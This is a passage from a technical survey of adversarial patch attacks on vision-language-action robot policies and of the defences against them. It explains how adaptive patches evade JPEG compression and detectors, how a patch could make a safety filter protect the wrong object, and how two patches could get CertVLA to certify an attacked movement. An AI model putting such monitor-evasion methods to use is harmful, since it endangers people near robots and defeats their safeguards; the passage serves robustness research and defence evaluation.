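| Filter | Part protected | Obstacles | No collision, unfiltered | No collision, filtered | Success, unfiltered | Success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | Fixed | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| Park and colleagues | Gripper | Moving | 23.8 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Mostly moving | 34.4 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
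| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | Fixed | 23.1 | 91.2 | 49.1 | 55.5 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the scenes and the rules for counting collisions differ. But Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own conditions, where it avoided collisions in 73.0% of rollouts and completed 68.1% of tasks. With their filter, the robot had a third as many collisions but completed fewer tasks. The share of successful, collision-free rollouts was about the same, at 52.1% for their filter and 54.4% for AEGIS.

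On the Object suite, the filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. In some of these failures, the policy tried to pick up something that the filter was protecting, so the arm stayed safe but made no progress.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAFEHARNESS* that this is a general weakness, because a barrier filter can block a movement but can't produce a better one. In their system, a coding agent plans a route before the arm moves, and separate software checks that the route clears the obstacle. A VLA takes over only near the point of contact. With GPT-6 Astra as the agent, the system completed 81.2% of SafeLIBERO tasks and avoided collisions in 91.9%. These results are good evidence for planning ahead, but the route still depends on boxes that a segmentation model draws in a camera image.

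### When a patch also misleads the filter

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. In their tests, 31% of rollouts still ended in a collision, even though no attacker was present. They attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors that break the proof's conditions (the wrong object, the wrong location or too small an ellipsoid), and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect.

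Agarwal measured how much the filter's benefit depends on placing the ellipsoid accurately. With the ellipsoid shifted by 25 mm, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions, and with a 50 mm shift it kept 73%. When the hazard itself moved 50 mm and the ellipsoid stayed behind, the filter kept only 28%. It can tolerate small errors, but perhaps not the errors that an attacker could cause.

AEGIS relies on a vision-language model to name the obstacle, so words printed on a patch could make it guard the wrong object. In 6 of 624 rollouts of Agarwal's similar system, without any attack, the model chose a plausible but wrong phrase and the filter protected another object. If the system names the obstacle only at the start, the mistake lasts for the whole rollout.

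KNOWS is more exposed because its filter and its policy depend on the same attention. EDPA and VASA patches already draw OpenVLA's attention to themselves. A patch stuck to a vase might make the vase look like the target, and KNOWS would then remove it from the list of obstacles just as the policy reached for it. A patch that scattered attention could instead make the filter treat the real target as an obstacle. Either attack might fail, because KNOWS averages a single head's attention over several steps and assigns it only to objects that a separate model has found.

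VLPSA is better protected in one respect, because on the real robot it builds its obstacle map from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, and a flat print can't easily change a laser's distance measurement. But the robot has to touch the object it is picking up, so a camera-based detector draws boxes around the object and the place to put it, and the software clears both boxes from the map. If a patch made the detector draw a box around somebody's hand, the filter could stop protecting the hand even though the lasers had measured it correctly.

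Better distance sensors can't completely solve this problem, because a collision filter for manipulation has to let the robot touch its target. An attacker who can change which object the filter exempts doesn't need to hide any object from the sensors. A workspace box applies to every object alike, so it needs no such exception.

There is still a good argument for these filters. A barrier function doesn't depend on why the policy chose a bad action, so it should handle an action caused by an attack as well as an ordinary mistake if it has the obstacle's correct position. A patch optimised only against the policy may not affect a separate detector. The attacker would then have to fool both at once, which should be harder, though patches sometimes transfer between models.

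None of the five papers on barrier filters and SAFEHARNESS's planner tested its system against an adversarial patch, so this advantage is unmeasured. An experiment could run the same patch twice, once with obstacle positions from the simulator and once with positions estimated from the camera. The first run would show how well the filter contains a policy misled by the patch. Any additional collisions in the second would come from the patch's effect on perception.

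Li and colleagues' word "absolute" is therefore too strong for filters that locate obstacles with a camera. It is more accurate for limits that use only joint sensors, but those limits don't prevent every kind of harm.

### Harm within the limits

A robot can fail every attacked task without leaving its workspace, for example by stopping. Li and colleagues describe FreezeVLA, an attack whose images make a policy ignore further instructions and stay still. An arm at rest satisfies every limit on position, speed and force. Stopping may be safe beside an empty table, but not if the robot is holding a pan over a flame or is supposed to help somebody stand up.

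A safety filter can also cause stalling. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the robot avoided the hazard but left the task unfinished in 1.5% of rollouts without a filter and 21.9% with one protecting the gripper, wrist and forearm. An attacker could try to exploit this by repeatedly pushing the policy towards an obstacle, so that the filter holds the arm back for the whole rollout.

The robot can also drop things. One of the seven numbers in an OpenVLA action controls the gripper, and limiting the arm's speed doesn't stop the gripper from opening. A 1 kg pan that falls one metre lands at about 4.4 m/s with nearly 10 joules of energy, compared with about 0.2 joules for the 6.75 kg arm from the collision example moving at 0.25 m/s. A developer can lower the gripper's maximum height, or keep it closed unless the joint sensors show that it is above an approved surface. Spilling is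 harder to prevent, because a cup of hot coffee can tip without moving quickly. Limiting the gripper's angle would help, but the robot would need an exception for pouring.

Sharp objects can injure people with very little force. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. The specification limits pressure as well as force, and its pressure limits for points on the hand range from 190 to 300 N/cm². A blade that presses with 10 N on 0.01 cm² produces 1,000 N/cm². The robot's normal force limit would not prevent such a cut, so the developer would have to cover the blade or keep people out of reach.

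Finally, the robot can deliver the wrong object, as Iranmanesh and Liu's household robot did, without moving too fast or pressing too hard. If a false label makes it bring the wrong medicine, the harm happens after the arm has stopped.

### Tasks that need force or reach

Strict limits also make a robot less useful. If an engineer lowers the speed from 1.38 to 0.39 m/s because a hand might get trapped, moving one metre takes about 2.6 seconds instead of 0.7. A robot that has to press a part into place with 200 N would exceed the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. A small workspace may exclude the shelf where the robot has to put things.

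Engineers can recover some of this performance without using a camera. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* found that calculating the arm's effective mass from its pose and direction of movement generally permits higher speeds than using the specification's constant estimate. The controller can get the pose and direction from the joint sensors. Padding also helps by making the contact less stiff. In the spring model, padding with a stiffness of 25 N/mm over a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm halves the force at a given speed, so the arm could move twice as fast within the same force limit.

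The limits can also vary by task or by place. A robot could press hard only when its joint sensors show that the tool is within a few millimetres of a fixture, where a finger wouldn't fit. It could move quickly across an area that people can't reach and slow down before leaving it.

Variable limits protect against an attack only if the attacker can't choose them. If the policy could request more force whenever the scene seemed to require it, a patch might trigger that request. DGUV requires a person to use an enabling switch when changing the safety limits, and the system must not allow hazardous changes. This suits a factory robot that repeats a few tasks. A general household robot might receive dozens of different instructions a day, and its owner would probably not approve new limits for each one.

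A language model could choose the limits from the instruction instead. RoboGuard, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, turns sentences such as "Stay away from laptop" into formal rules about distance. If the instruction comes from a trusted user, a sticker can't change the rule. But the robot still has to find the laptop, normally with a camera.

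## Attackers who know the defence

Most published tests of these defences use patches optimised against the undefended policy. A real attacker may know which defence the robot runs, because researchers publish their methods, and can look for a patch that defeats it. The dispute over where a defence belongs therefore depends on how much protection it still gives against such an attacker. Any defence that processes camera images could lose much of its protection, while limits on workspace, speed and force that use only the joint sensors lose none, because a patch can't change those limits.

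### A fair adaptive test

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the patch against the policy and the defence together. The test is fair to the defender if the attacker stays within the limits the defence is meant to cover, such as one patch of a stated size. It is realistic if the attacker puts in at least as much effort as against the undefended policy and tries several goals, positions and random starting points. The reported result should be for the most harmful patch, since a real attacker would use that one.

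Suppose a filter paints over every bright red area, and every patch in the test collection happens to be red. The filter gets a perfect score because of the colours in the collection, but an attacker who knows about the filter prints a green patch and the robot fails as before.

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) defended a policy by JPEG-compressing its camera images at quality 50 (lower numbers discard more detail). Against a patch made without regard to compression, the policy failed 2% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. When they accounted for compression while optimising the patch, the policy failed 28.7%. Compression still helped, because the policy failed nearly every task without it, but the test with the first patch had understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of about 14.

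DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also got past compression, without any adaptation. At quality 10, which discards far more detail, it made OpenVLA fail 90% of rollouts and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, fail all of them. Without a patch, OpenVLA failed 23% and π0-FAST failed 14%.

This problem is older than robot policies. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers and broke six completely and one partly. Those seven made it hard to calculate how each pixel affects the output, so the usual attacks failed even though harmful images still existed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more, whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific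 defence. Adaptive tests by a defence's own developers are useful, but a more determined attacker may still do better.

### Two adaptive tests of the consistency check

Wang, Xu and Li ran two such tests on their consistency check, which compares where the policy's vision features place the arm with where the joint sensors place it. Both tests used versions of UADA, the attack that aims at large errors in the movement, and gave the attacker an additional goal:

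- In the feature-preserving test, the patch also had to leave the features of the real arm unchanged.
- In the detection-aware test, the patch also had to keep the discrepancy score low, so the attacker was working directly against the alarm.

Each test was repeated with different weights on the attacker's additional goal, which was to preserve the arm's features or avoid detection. With a small weight, the patch still made the robot fail but was easy to detect. With a large weight, the patch met the additional goal, but its effect on the robot dropped to about that of random noise.

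The paper plots this trade-off without giving figures for the points in between, but its other results indicate the two ends. At one end, OpenVLA completed none of its rollouts on the Spatial suite under ordinary UADA, and the check flagged 99.8% of attacked images on that suite, averaged over all the attacks. At the other, random noise patches do little harm and are seldom flagged.

Partly evasive patches matter because a patch doesn't have to avoid detection at every step to do damage. Horiba and colleagues found that a UADA patch that appeared only three times per rollout lowered π0.5's success on the Long suite from 54.4% to 46.8%. A patch that the check occasionally missed could do similar damage. Ruling this out would require measuring task success against partly evasive patches with both the check and its masking running.

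The detection-aware test is demanding because the attacker knew the score exactly, but its scope is narrow. Wang, Xu and Li tested one policy, OpenVLA, on one suite, and started from UADA, an attack whose patches already tend to resemble a robot arm. Hiding that resemblance may remove most of UADA's strength but barely weaken an attack that misleads the policy about an object. The trade-off between evading detection and attack strength may also be weaker for a policy that depends less on seeing its arm, such as π0.5, which still completed nearly all its tasks with the gripper painted black.

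An attacker can choose the patch's position as well as its content. For π0 on the Long suite, the probability that an image with a VLA-Hijack patch scored higher than a clean one was 0.952 when the patch was at least seven grid squares from the arm and 0.902 when it was one to three squares away. The drop is modest, but nobody had optimised these patches to avoid detection.

So the tests are good evidence that an attacker can't easily hide a UADA patch from the check on OpenVLA, but they provide little evidence about attacks that don't depend on confusing the policy about its arm.

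### What the other attackers knew

The attackers in tests of other defences usually knew less:

| Defence | Patches in the tests | Attacker's knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues | EDPA, UADA, UPA | Not stated |
| Attention-protective fine-tuning, Yin and Zhang | New VASA patches, among others | Full access to the defended encoder |
| RECLAIM, Zhu and colleagues | Four attacks, made in advance | None |
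| PAD and APEX, as tested by Zhu and colleagues | UADA, made in advance | None |
| Feature suppression, Horiba and colleagues | One UADA patch per policy | None |
| Consistency check, Wang, Xu and Li | Existing attacks and two adaptive versions of UADA | Features or detection score, in the adaptive tests |
| CertVLA, Lu, Peng and colleagues | Existing patch and texture attacks | The proof allows full knowledge |
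| JPEG compression, Tae and Lee | DRIFT, with and without adaptation | The compression step, in the adaptive test |

Among the training methods, Yin and Zhang's had the most informative test, but inconsistencies in their results table make the result hard to trust. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method, which lowered OpenVLA's average failure rate from 100% to 28.6% under the paper's own attack, AGSD. The reduced failure rates ranged from 14.2% to 56.8% across the four suites.

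AGSD draws the action tokens' attention to the patch, and the defence trains the encoder to keep that attention away from it. The result shows that the training counters the mechanism it was designed for, but an attacker who knew about the defence would probably target a different mechanism. Changing the attack's goal already helped against Xu and colleagues' encoder, which was trained on EDPA patches and was least resistant to UADA.

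Horiba and colleagues chose which internal feature to suppress by switching a UADA patch on and off. At test time, their detector caught 82% to 85% of the attacked steps on π0.5. A patch from another attack might not activate the same feature, and the researchers left unseen attacks to future work.

RECLAIM's results hold across four attacks, but its design suggests two ways an informed attacker might evade it. The defence edits one region at a time, so a second patch might remain visible. It also finds patches by the attention they attract, so a patch that disrupted the robot's movement without attracting much attention might go undetected. Zhu and colleagues tested neither case.

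RECLAIM picks one edit from a list instead of computing a smooth function of the image, so an attacker can't easily calculate how each pixel affects its output. This is unlikely to offer lasting protection, because attackers can optimise patches without that calculation. The black-box version of DURA uses only the actions that the policy returns, and its patches made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of rollouts, compared with 39.5% for an unoptimised, ordinary-looking patch.

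By default, DURA allows up to 204,800 queries per patch. If each query required a full RECLAIM decision, which takes 5.9 seconds, the search would take about two weeks on one graphics card and less on several. The search might still fail, since RECLAIM's choices also depend on earlier images, but the time alone wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

An attacker who uses printed words can sometimes adapt simply by changing the wording or lettering. Someone who knows that a robot blurs all the text it detects could try handwriting that the text detector misses. A fair test would let the attacker choose the words, script and style after learning how the defence works.

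### DRIFT and the apparent robustness of flow matching

An unsuitable attack can make even an undefended policy look robust. Policies that use flow matching, such as π0 and π0.5, had a reputation for resisting disturbances, partly because of a benchmark by Guo and colleagues. Tae and Lee suspected that the attacks were badly suited to these policies. UADA and EDPA don't target the steps in which such a policy turns random noise into movements, whereas DRIFT aims to disturb those steps directly.

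Tae and Lee report the share of tasks that a patch breaks among those the policy can otherwise complete:

attack success = (clean success − attacked success) / clean success

Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the results in per cent were:

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| UADA | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| EDPA | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 99.8 | 99.3 |

The DRIFT patch for π0 was 32 pixels wide and covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image. π0.5 withstood patches of that size, so attacking it required one 64 pixels wide. Tae and Lee optimised each patch on images from the Spatial suite alone, and it worked unchanged on the other three suites. In the five rollouts they examined in detail, the attacked π0 closed its gripper after about four steps, compared with about 46 without the patch. It then moved around with the gripper shut, and its closest distance to the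 object averaged 18.6 cm.

The averages also understate how well an older attack could do. On π0.5's Spatial suite, UADA broke 34.7% of tasks on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. That average and spread are possible only if one run broke at least 87% of tasks, so the other two evidently broke far fewer. An attacker would keep the patch from the successful run, so averaging over runs made π0.5 look safer than it was.

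DRIFT's success changes how to read earlier results on π0. In Wang, Xu and Li's experiments, UPA-RFAS and EDPA did little damage to π0 even without a defence, so keeping π0's success rate high under such attacks is not a hard test of a defence. The same limitation applies to CertVLA's results on π0, since the patch attacks there included UPA-RFAS.

DRIFT places its patch over the gripper, which creates a separate problem. The consistency check and RECLAIM both largely exempt the area covered by the robot's body, which may also protect a patch stuck there. The check might still detect the patch if the patch suppressed the arm's features, but nobody appears to have tested either defence against DRIFT.

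DRIFT requires access to the policy's parameters, and its patches don't transfer well between policies. A 64-pixel patch made for π0 broke 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, hardly more than random pixels did, and one made for π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's. The attacker would also have to reach the gripper to put a sticker on it. Tae and Lee pasted their patches into simulated images instead of printing them.

Encoder training might help against DRIFT, but that is also untested. Zhang, Yin and colleagues trained only OpenVLA, and they note that extending their method to a flow-matching policy would first require finding the equivalent attention path.

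### When a certificate's assumptions fail

CertVLA's proof covers even a patch designed with full knowledge of the masks and the threshold. But it assumes that the attacker changes only one connected region in each camera image and that this region is small enough to fit under one mask.

Two patches break this assumption, and CertVLA might not detect the attack. Suppose the patches are far apart and either one is enough to push the arm 12 mm to the right. If the first mask covers an empty corner, both patches stay visible. Each second mask can hide at most one of them, so the other still pushes the arm to the right and all the predictions agree. CertVLA would then accept the first mask and certify a movement caused by the attack. If the accepted mask happened to hide one patch, some second mask would hide the other and the guarantee would hold, but the defender can't tell which case applies.

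An oversized patch can cause the same failure if the part outside the mask can still mislead the policy. DRIFT's 32-pixel patch for π0 would fit within a 38-pixel limit, but its 64-pixel patch for π0.5 would not. To cover a 64-pixel patch while still using 25 masks, each mask would have to be 96 pixels wide and hide 18% of the image instead of 11%. Lu, Peng and colleagues found that both defended and certified success fell as they covered larger patches.

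If dual-mask rollout correctness does not hold instead, the robot may fail a certified task. This is less serious than a false certificate because the statement about the robot's movements is still true.

An attacker whose patch is within the limits may try to make every mask fail the agreement test. If they all fail, CertVLA uses the prediction from the mask with the lowest disagreement score. To save time, it stops checking a mask once one comparison exceeds the threshold, so the score may come from only a few comparisons. The chosen mask may leave the patch in full view, and the proof does not cover the resulting movement.

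The certified success rates therefore also need an adaptive test, in which the attacker tries to make the checks fail. This test would measure how often the robot has to act without a guarantee.

### Patches that look natural

Many purifiers look for content that seems out of place, such as dense texture or sharp borders. DURA uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures, to make patches that look like ordinary images. On six measures of visual quality, scenes with DURA's patches were closer overall to the unpatched scene than scenes with patches from TMA, UPA or UADA. DURA's patches were also at least as effective as the others, and with full access to the policy, DURA made both OpenVLA and π0-FAST fail every rollout.

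These results come from tests against JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and added noise, which alter the whole image without searching for a patch. They therefore don't show that natural-looking patches escape purifiers. PAD or RECLAIM might still find a DURA patch, particularly RECLAIM, which looks for unusual attention instead of unusual texture.

The best measurements of how detectors handle natural-looking content come from Wang, Xu and Li's test with a second robot arm in the scene. All the image-only detectors did much worse in that test than the check against the joint sensors. One of them, Feature Squeezing, compares the model's predictions before and after simple changes to the image. It scored at least 0.90 against every optimised patch on OpenVLA but only 0.53 against the arm, hardly better than guessing.

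Cues based on visual oddness can fail when the misleading content looks normal. But the extra arm was an ordinary picture of a robot, and checking the camera image against the joint sensors is unusually well suited to detecting that. A natural-looking patch that didn't resemble an arm might evade both this consistency check and the image-only detectors, or it might evade neither.

Tae and Lee made their patch less conspicuous in a simpler way, by restricting it to shades of grey to blend in with the dark gripper. It still made every task fail when they allowed it to change the pixels about twice as much as a coloured patch. They didn't run a detector on it either.

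### A common test

No one appears to have published an attack on CertVLA, RECLAIM or the consistency check yet. All three defences date from the second half of 2026, so other researchers have had little time to try.

To settle which defences work against attackers who know them, an independent team would have to test them all under the same conditions. The team would use the same LIBERO tasks and the same policies, including at least OpenVLA and one flow-matching policy, since attacks suited to one can fail on the other. Every patch would have the same maximum size, and the attacker could place it on the background, beside the target or on the gripper. A plain grey patch in each position would serve as the control.

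The attacker would try three attacks on each defence: one using patches made against the undefended policy, one using full knowledge of the defence, and one using only the defended robot's actions. The difference in success rate between the first two would show how much the usual tests overstate robustness. The third would reveal defences that only make the attacker's calculations harder.

The attacker's budget should be a fixed number of optimisation steps or queries, not hours. A time limit would make a slow defence look robust just because each query takes longer. Each attempt should also use several random starts and choose the best patch on separate rollouts before the final test.

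The final test needs enough rollouts to tell the defences apart. With 240 rollouts per defence, as in RECLAIM's tests, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 500 rollouts on each of the four suites, or 2,000 per defence, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

The test should include two patches at once and, as a separate case, one patch slightly too large for CertVLA's masks. These results should be reported separately because CertVLA's guarantee doesn't cover either case. If RECLAIM or the consistency check kept most of its success rate against the informed attacker, an operator could protect an existing policy without retraining it. If both failed but a fine-tuned encoder still worked, there would be a much stronger case for building the defence into the policy's training. If only certified movements stayed within their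 bounds, the operator would have to accept the masks' drawbacks and provide a safe way to act when no certificate is available.

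## How quickly a defence must act

A defence that finds and removes every patch may still act too late. By then the arm may have moved away from the task or closed its gripper too early, and the policy has to continue from there. If policies usually recover from such positions, a slow defence is good enough. Otherwise, speed matters as much as accuracy.

Research on faults unrelated to attacks gives some reason to worry about slow defences. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for part of a rollout and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm worked normally after the release. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an adversarial patch does more lasting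 damage than ordinary errors of the same size.

### Removing the patch partway through

Wu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Long and Goal suites, with an EDPA patch pasted into both camera images. The policy executes eight actions per image at 20 actions a second, so an action chunk lasts 0.4 seconds. With the patch in view throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal. The main experiment had three steps:

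1. Find the onset of the attack, since a patch can be in view for some time before it matters. The onset is the first of two consecutive chunks in which the patch changes the predicted actions more than a random patch does in 95% of cases.
2. Save the state of the simulation at the onset and one, two and five chunks later.
3. Restore each saved state, remove the patch, and let the same policy continue with the steps it has left.

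The rollout was recoverable from that state if the policy then completed the task.

The comparison works only if the restored state is exact. LIBERO's standard snapshots omit the gripper's internal command, the current camera image, and some variables that determine the position and appearance of fixtures. These omissions changed the policy's next action, so Wu and colleagues saved the missing values. Restored rollouts then reproduced the original actions exactly.

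### Patches compared with ordinary errors

Several ordinary causes could explain a low recovery rate, so the experimenters repeated the procedure under four other conditions:

- **Clean images.** If the policy failed here too, it might simply have had too few steps left.
- **A random patch** of the same size in the same place. This tests whether covering part of the scene is enough to cause the loss.
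- **Equal error size.** There is no patch, but the software adds an error to each chunk's actions. The error is as large as the one the adversarial patch caused at that point, and its direction is random and changes with every chunk. This tests whether the size of the errors explains the loss.
- **Fixed error direction.** This works the same way, but the random direction stays the same for the whole rollout. Errors in changing directions partly cancel out, whereas a steady push carries the arm further, so this tests whether persistence explains the loss.

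In the last two conditions, the added error is

η = ρ · u / m(u)

where ρ is the average size of the patch's error across the action's components, u the random direction, and m(u) the average size of u's components.

The policy completed every rollout in the clean condition. The recovery rates in the other conditions, in per cent, were:

| Suite | Chunks after onset | Adversarial patch | Fixed direction | Equal size | Random patch |
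|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Long | 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Long | 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Long | 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| Goal | 0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 1 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 97.8 |
| Goal | 2 | 75.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| Goal | 5 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

After five chunks, or two seconds, 36.2% of attacked rollouts on Long were still recoverable, compared with 89.9% for errors of equal size and 87.0% for errors in a fixed direction. The gap to the fixed-direction control is 50.7 points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3) and appeared in all ten tasks. Most of the loss therefore isn't explained by covering part of the scene, making large errors or pushing steadily in one direction. Perhaps the patch pushes the arm in directions especially harmful to the task, which a random direction seldom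 does, but the experiments don't identify the mechanism.

The original OpenVLA recovered even less often. After the same two seconds on Long, it completed 3.0% of attacked rollouts and 42.4% of those with a random patch. That comparison uses only 33 rollouts, and the low completion rate with the random patch means that occlusion alone caused many of the failures.

All these results come from one family of attacks on two closely related policies in simulation, with the patch pasted into the images at a fixed position. Other attacks may leave less time. Under DRIFT, π0 closed its gripper after about four steps, half the length of these chunks.

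### Why the robot did not recover

No object left the workspace in any rollout, and every failure came from running out of steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that the robot mainly lost the ability to finish in time and did not change the scene irreversibly. The evidence for this is limited because a LIBERO rollout normally fails only by running out of steps, so a rollout in which the arm knocked a bowl over would have ended the same way.

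On the Goal suite, the arm hardly touched anything under any condition, yet recovery fell almost as far as on Long, so the arm's position probably explains most of the loss on Goal. Lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the median onset on Long was at step 58, and five chunks later the policy would still have had about 420 of the usual 520 steps. The policy may have got stuck in positions that its training data doesn't cover. If so, moving the arm back could help more than allowing extra time.

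### The recovery adapter

To measure how much a late response can help, Wu and colleagues trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra parameters for the policy. They collected states from attacked rollouts and kept those from which the original policy succeeded without the patch but failed with it. Given a patched image, the adapter learned to produce the action that the original policy would choose for the same image without the patch. It doesn't detect or remove the patch, which stayed in view for the rest of each test rollout.

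The experimenters switched the adapter on either one or five chunks after the onset, using EDPA patches that it had not trained on. They compared it with offline adversarial fine-tuning, which pastes patches onto ordinary demonstration images and includes no states where the robot has gone off course. The success rates in per cent were:

| Method | Long, after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 |
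|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Ordinary image changes | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Offline adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7 | 21.8 | 85.7 | 45.2 |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 39.3 |

Offline fine-tuning did about as well as the adapter, so training on off-course states brought no clear benefit. With only 26 eligible rollouts on Long and 28 on Goal, each repeated for three training runs, small differences between the methods are weak evidence. Delay had a much clearer effect. Waiting four more chunks, or 1.6 seconds, lowered the adapter's performance by 27 points on Long and 49 on Goal.

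The adapter left clean success on Long unchanged at 93.3%, so an operator could run it from the start of every rollout, as with a fine-tuned encoder. A defence built into the policy acts on the first attacked image without an alarm, which is a strong argument for training if the protection also holds against other attacks.

### Delays while the scene keeps moving

RECLAIM fully examines the image only once every 20 steps, so a patch that appears just after one examination can remain untreated for up to two and a half eight-step chunks, or one second at OpenVLA-OFT's speed. For this delay, linear interpolation between the results for two and five chunks gives a recovery rate of about 60% on Long and 69% on Goal.

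This is a worst case, because the patch might appear later in the interval or take some time to affect the policy. It is also only an illustration, since Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM mainly on OpenVLA, which takes a new image at every step. Their success rates don't include this delay, though, because the patches were in view from the start. The policy can also be left unprotected later in a rollout. If the chosen edit fails a check between two full examinations, RECLAIM leaves the image unedited until the second examination.

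The calculation also assumes that the examination takes no time. Simulators usually pause while the defence computes, and in LIBERO nothing would move on its own anyway, so a slow defence only makes the task take longer. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds targets that keep moving while the policy computes. With a plate moving at 10 cm per second, a delay of 100 ms lowered π0.5's success in placing a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success in picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets hardly moved, even a 200 ms delay lowered success by only a few points.

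*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a large VLA usually takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to compute, before any defence adds to that time. The plate would travel 59 cm in the 5.9 seconds RECLAIM needs for a full decision. CertVLA's repeated masking could cause similar delays.

A robot can avoid pausing by executing actions it has already computed while it computes the next ones. In a task that involved dropping a package into a moving basket, this raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% at a delay of 200 ms. During an attack, however, those actions may be based on an image that the defence hasn't finished checking. The operator must either accept that risk or make the robot wait for each check, which makes it react late to changes in the scene.

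### Detecting a failing task

A robot can also watch for signs that its task is failing, whatever the cause. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to calculate a failure score from a VLA's internal features. This detector adds less than a millisecond per step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold. In simulation, a failed rollout scored higher than a successful one 81% of the time on average for tasks the detector had trained on, and 78% for tasks it had not.

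These tests included no patches. A patch alters the same features that SAFE uses, which could make the failure easier to detect or give an attacker a way to hide it. An alarm that detects failure may also come later than one that detects the patch, because the robot often has to go wrong first. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals that need little compute, one of which detects failures early but less accurately than the other.

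Other detectors predict what the robot's actions will do. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of failure from the proposed actions before the robot executes them, which could in principle prevent the first wrong movement. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts what the camera should show as a chunk of actions proceeds, and rewrites the remaining actions if the images don't match. In simulation, it caught 77.9% of failures in time with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. However, it might miss many patch attacks, because a patch makes the policy output the wrong movement but the arm still carries that movement out correctly, so the camera may show what CheckVLA predicted.

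### The cost of false alarms

If every alarm stops the robot, false alarms can cost more than the failures they are meant to prevent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many an operator can afford when the robot responds by resetting the scene and starting again. In simplified form, the highest acceptable false alarm rate is

f = p / (1 − p) × (saving per detected failure) / (cost per false alarm)

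where p is the share of rollouts that would fail. They assumed that a typical successful rollout costs a tenth as much as a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, with p at 13.7%, stopping a failing rollout at once then saves about 0.23 resets, and a false alarm costs slightly more than one. Across two policies, even a perfect detector could afford false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful rollouts. A detector modelled on SAFE, which they had set to a 5% rate, reached 26.5% on held-out tasks.

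Frequent attacks would raise p and make more false alarms acceptable. When the experimenters added enough noise to make 87 of 150 rollouts fail, a false-alarm rate of about 10% was acceptable for a detector that missed nothing. The calculation covers only time and resets, so an operator worried about injuries might accept many more false alarms. A milder response, such as the brief masking in Wang, Xu and Li's consistency check, also makes each false alarm less disruptive.

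### Responding to an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes two kinds of stop on the Franka Panda arm. In a soft stop, the motors brake the arm. In a hard stop, the brakes engage and the motor power goes off. The NimbRo team made its arms restart automatically unless somebody had pressed the emergency stop. This works well after an accidental bump, but if a patch is still in view, restarting lets the attack continue.

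**Holding** keeps the motors on, the arm still and the gripper as it was, so the robot doesn't drop what it is carrying. It suits an uncertain alarm because the robot can resume as soon as a slower check finds nothing wrong. In a still scene, holding does little harm beyond delaying the task. It also prevents further drift, which matters when two seconds of movement under attack can make most rollouts unrecoverable.

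Returning the robot to an earlier position can undo some of the drift. In *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026), a person disturbed a two-armed robot during six tasks, for example by moving objects or reopening drawers. The robot succeeded in 18.3% of rollouts without help, and in 76.7% when it returned to an earlier position known to be a good starting point. When it moved back only until the alarm cleared, it succeeded in 20.8%. A patch defence that resumes the task as soon as the image looks clean might also help little.

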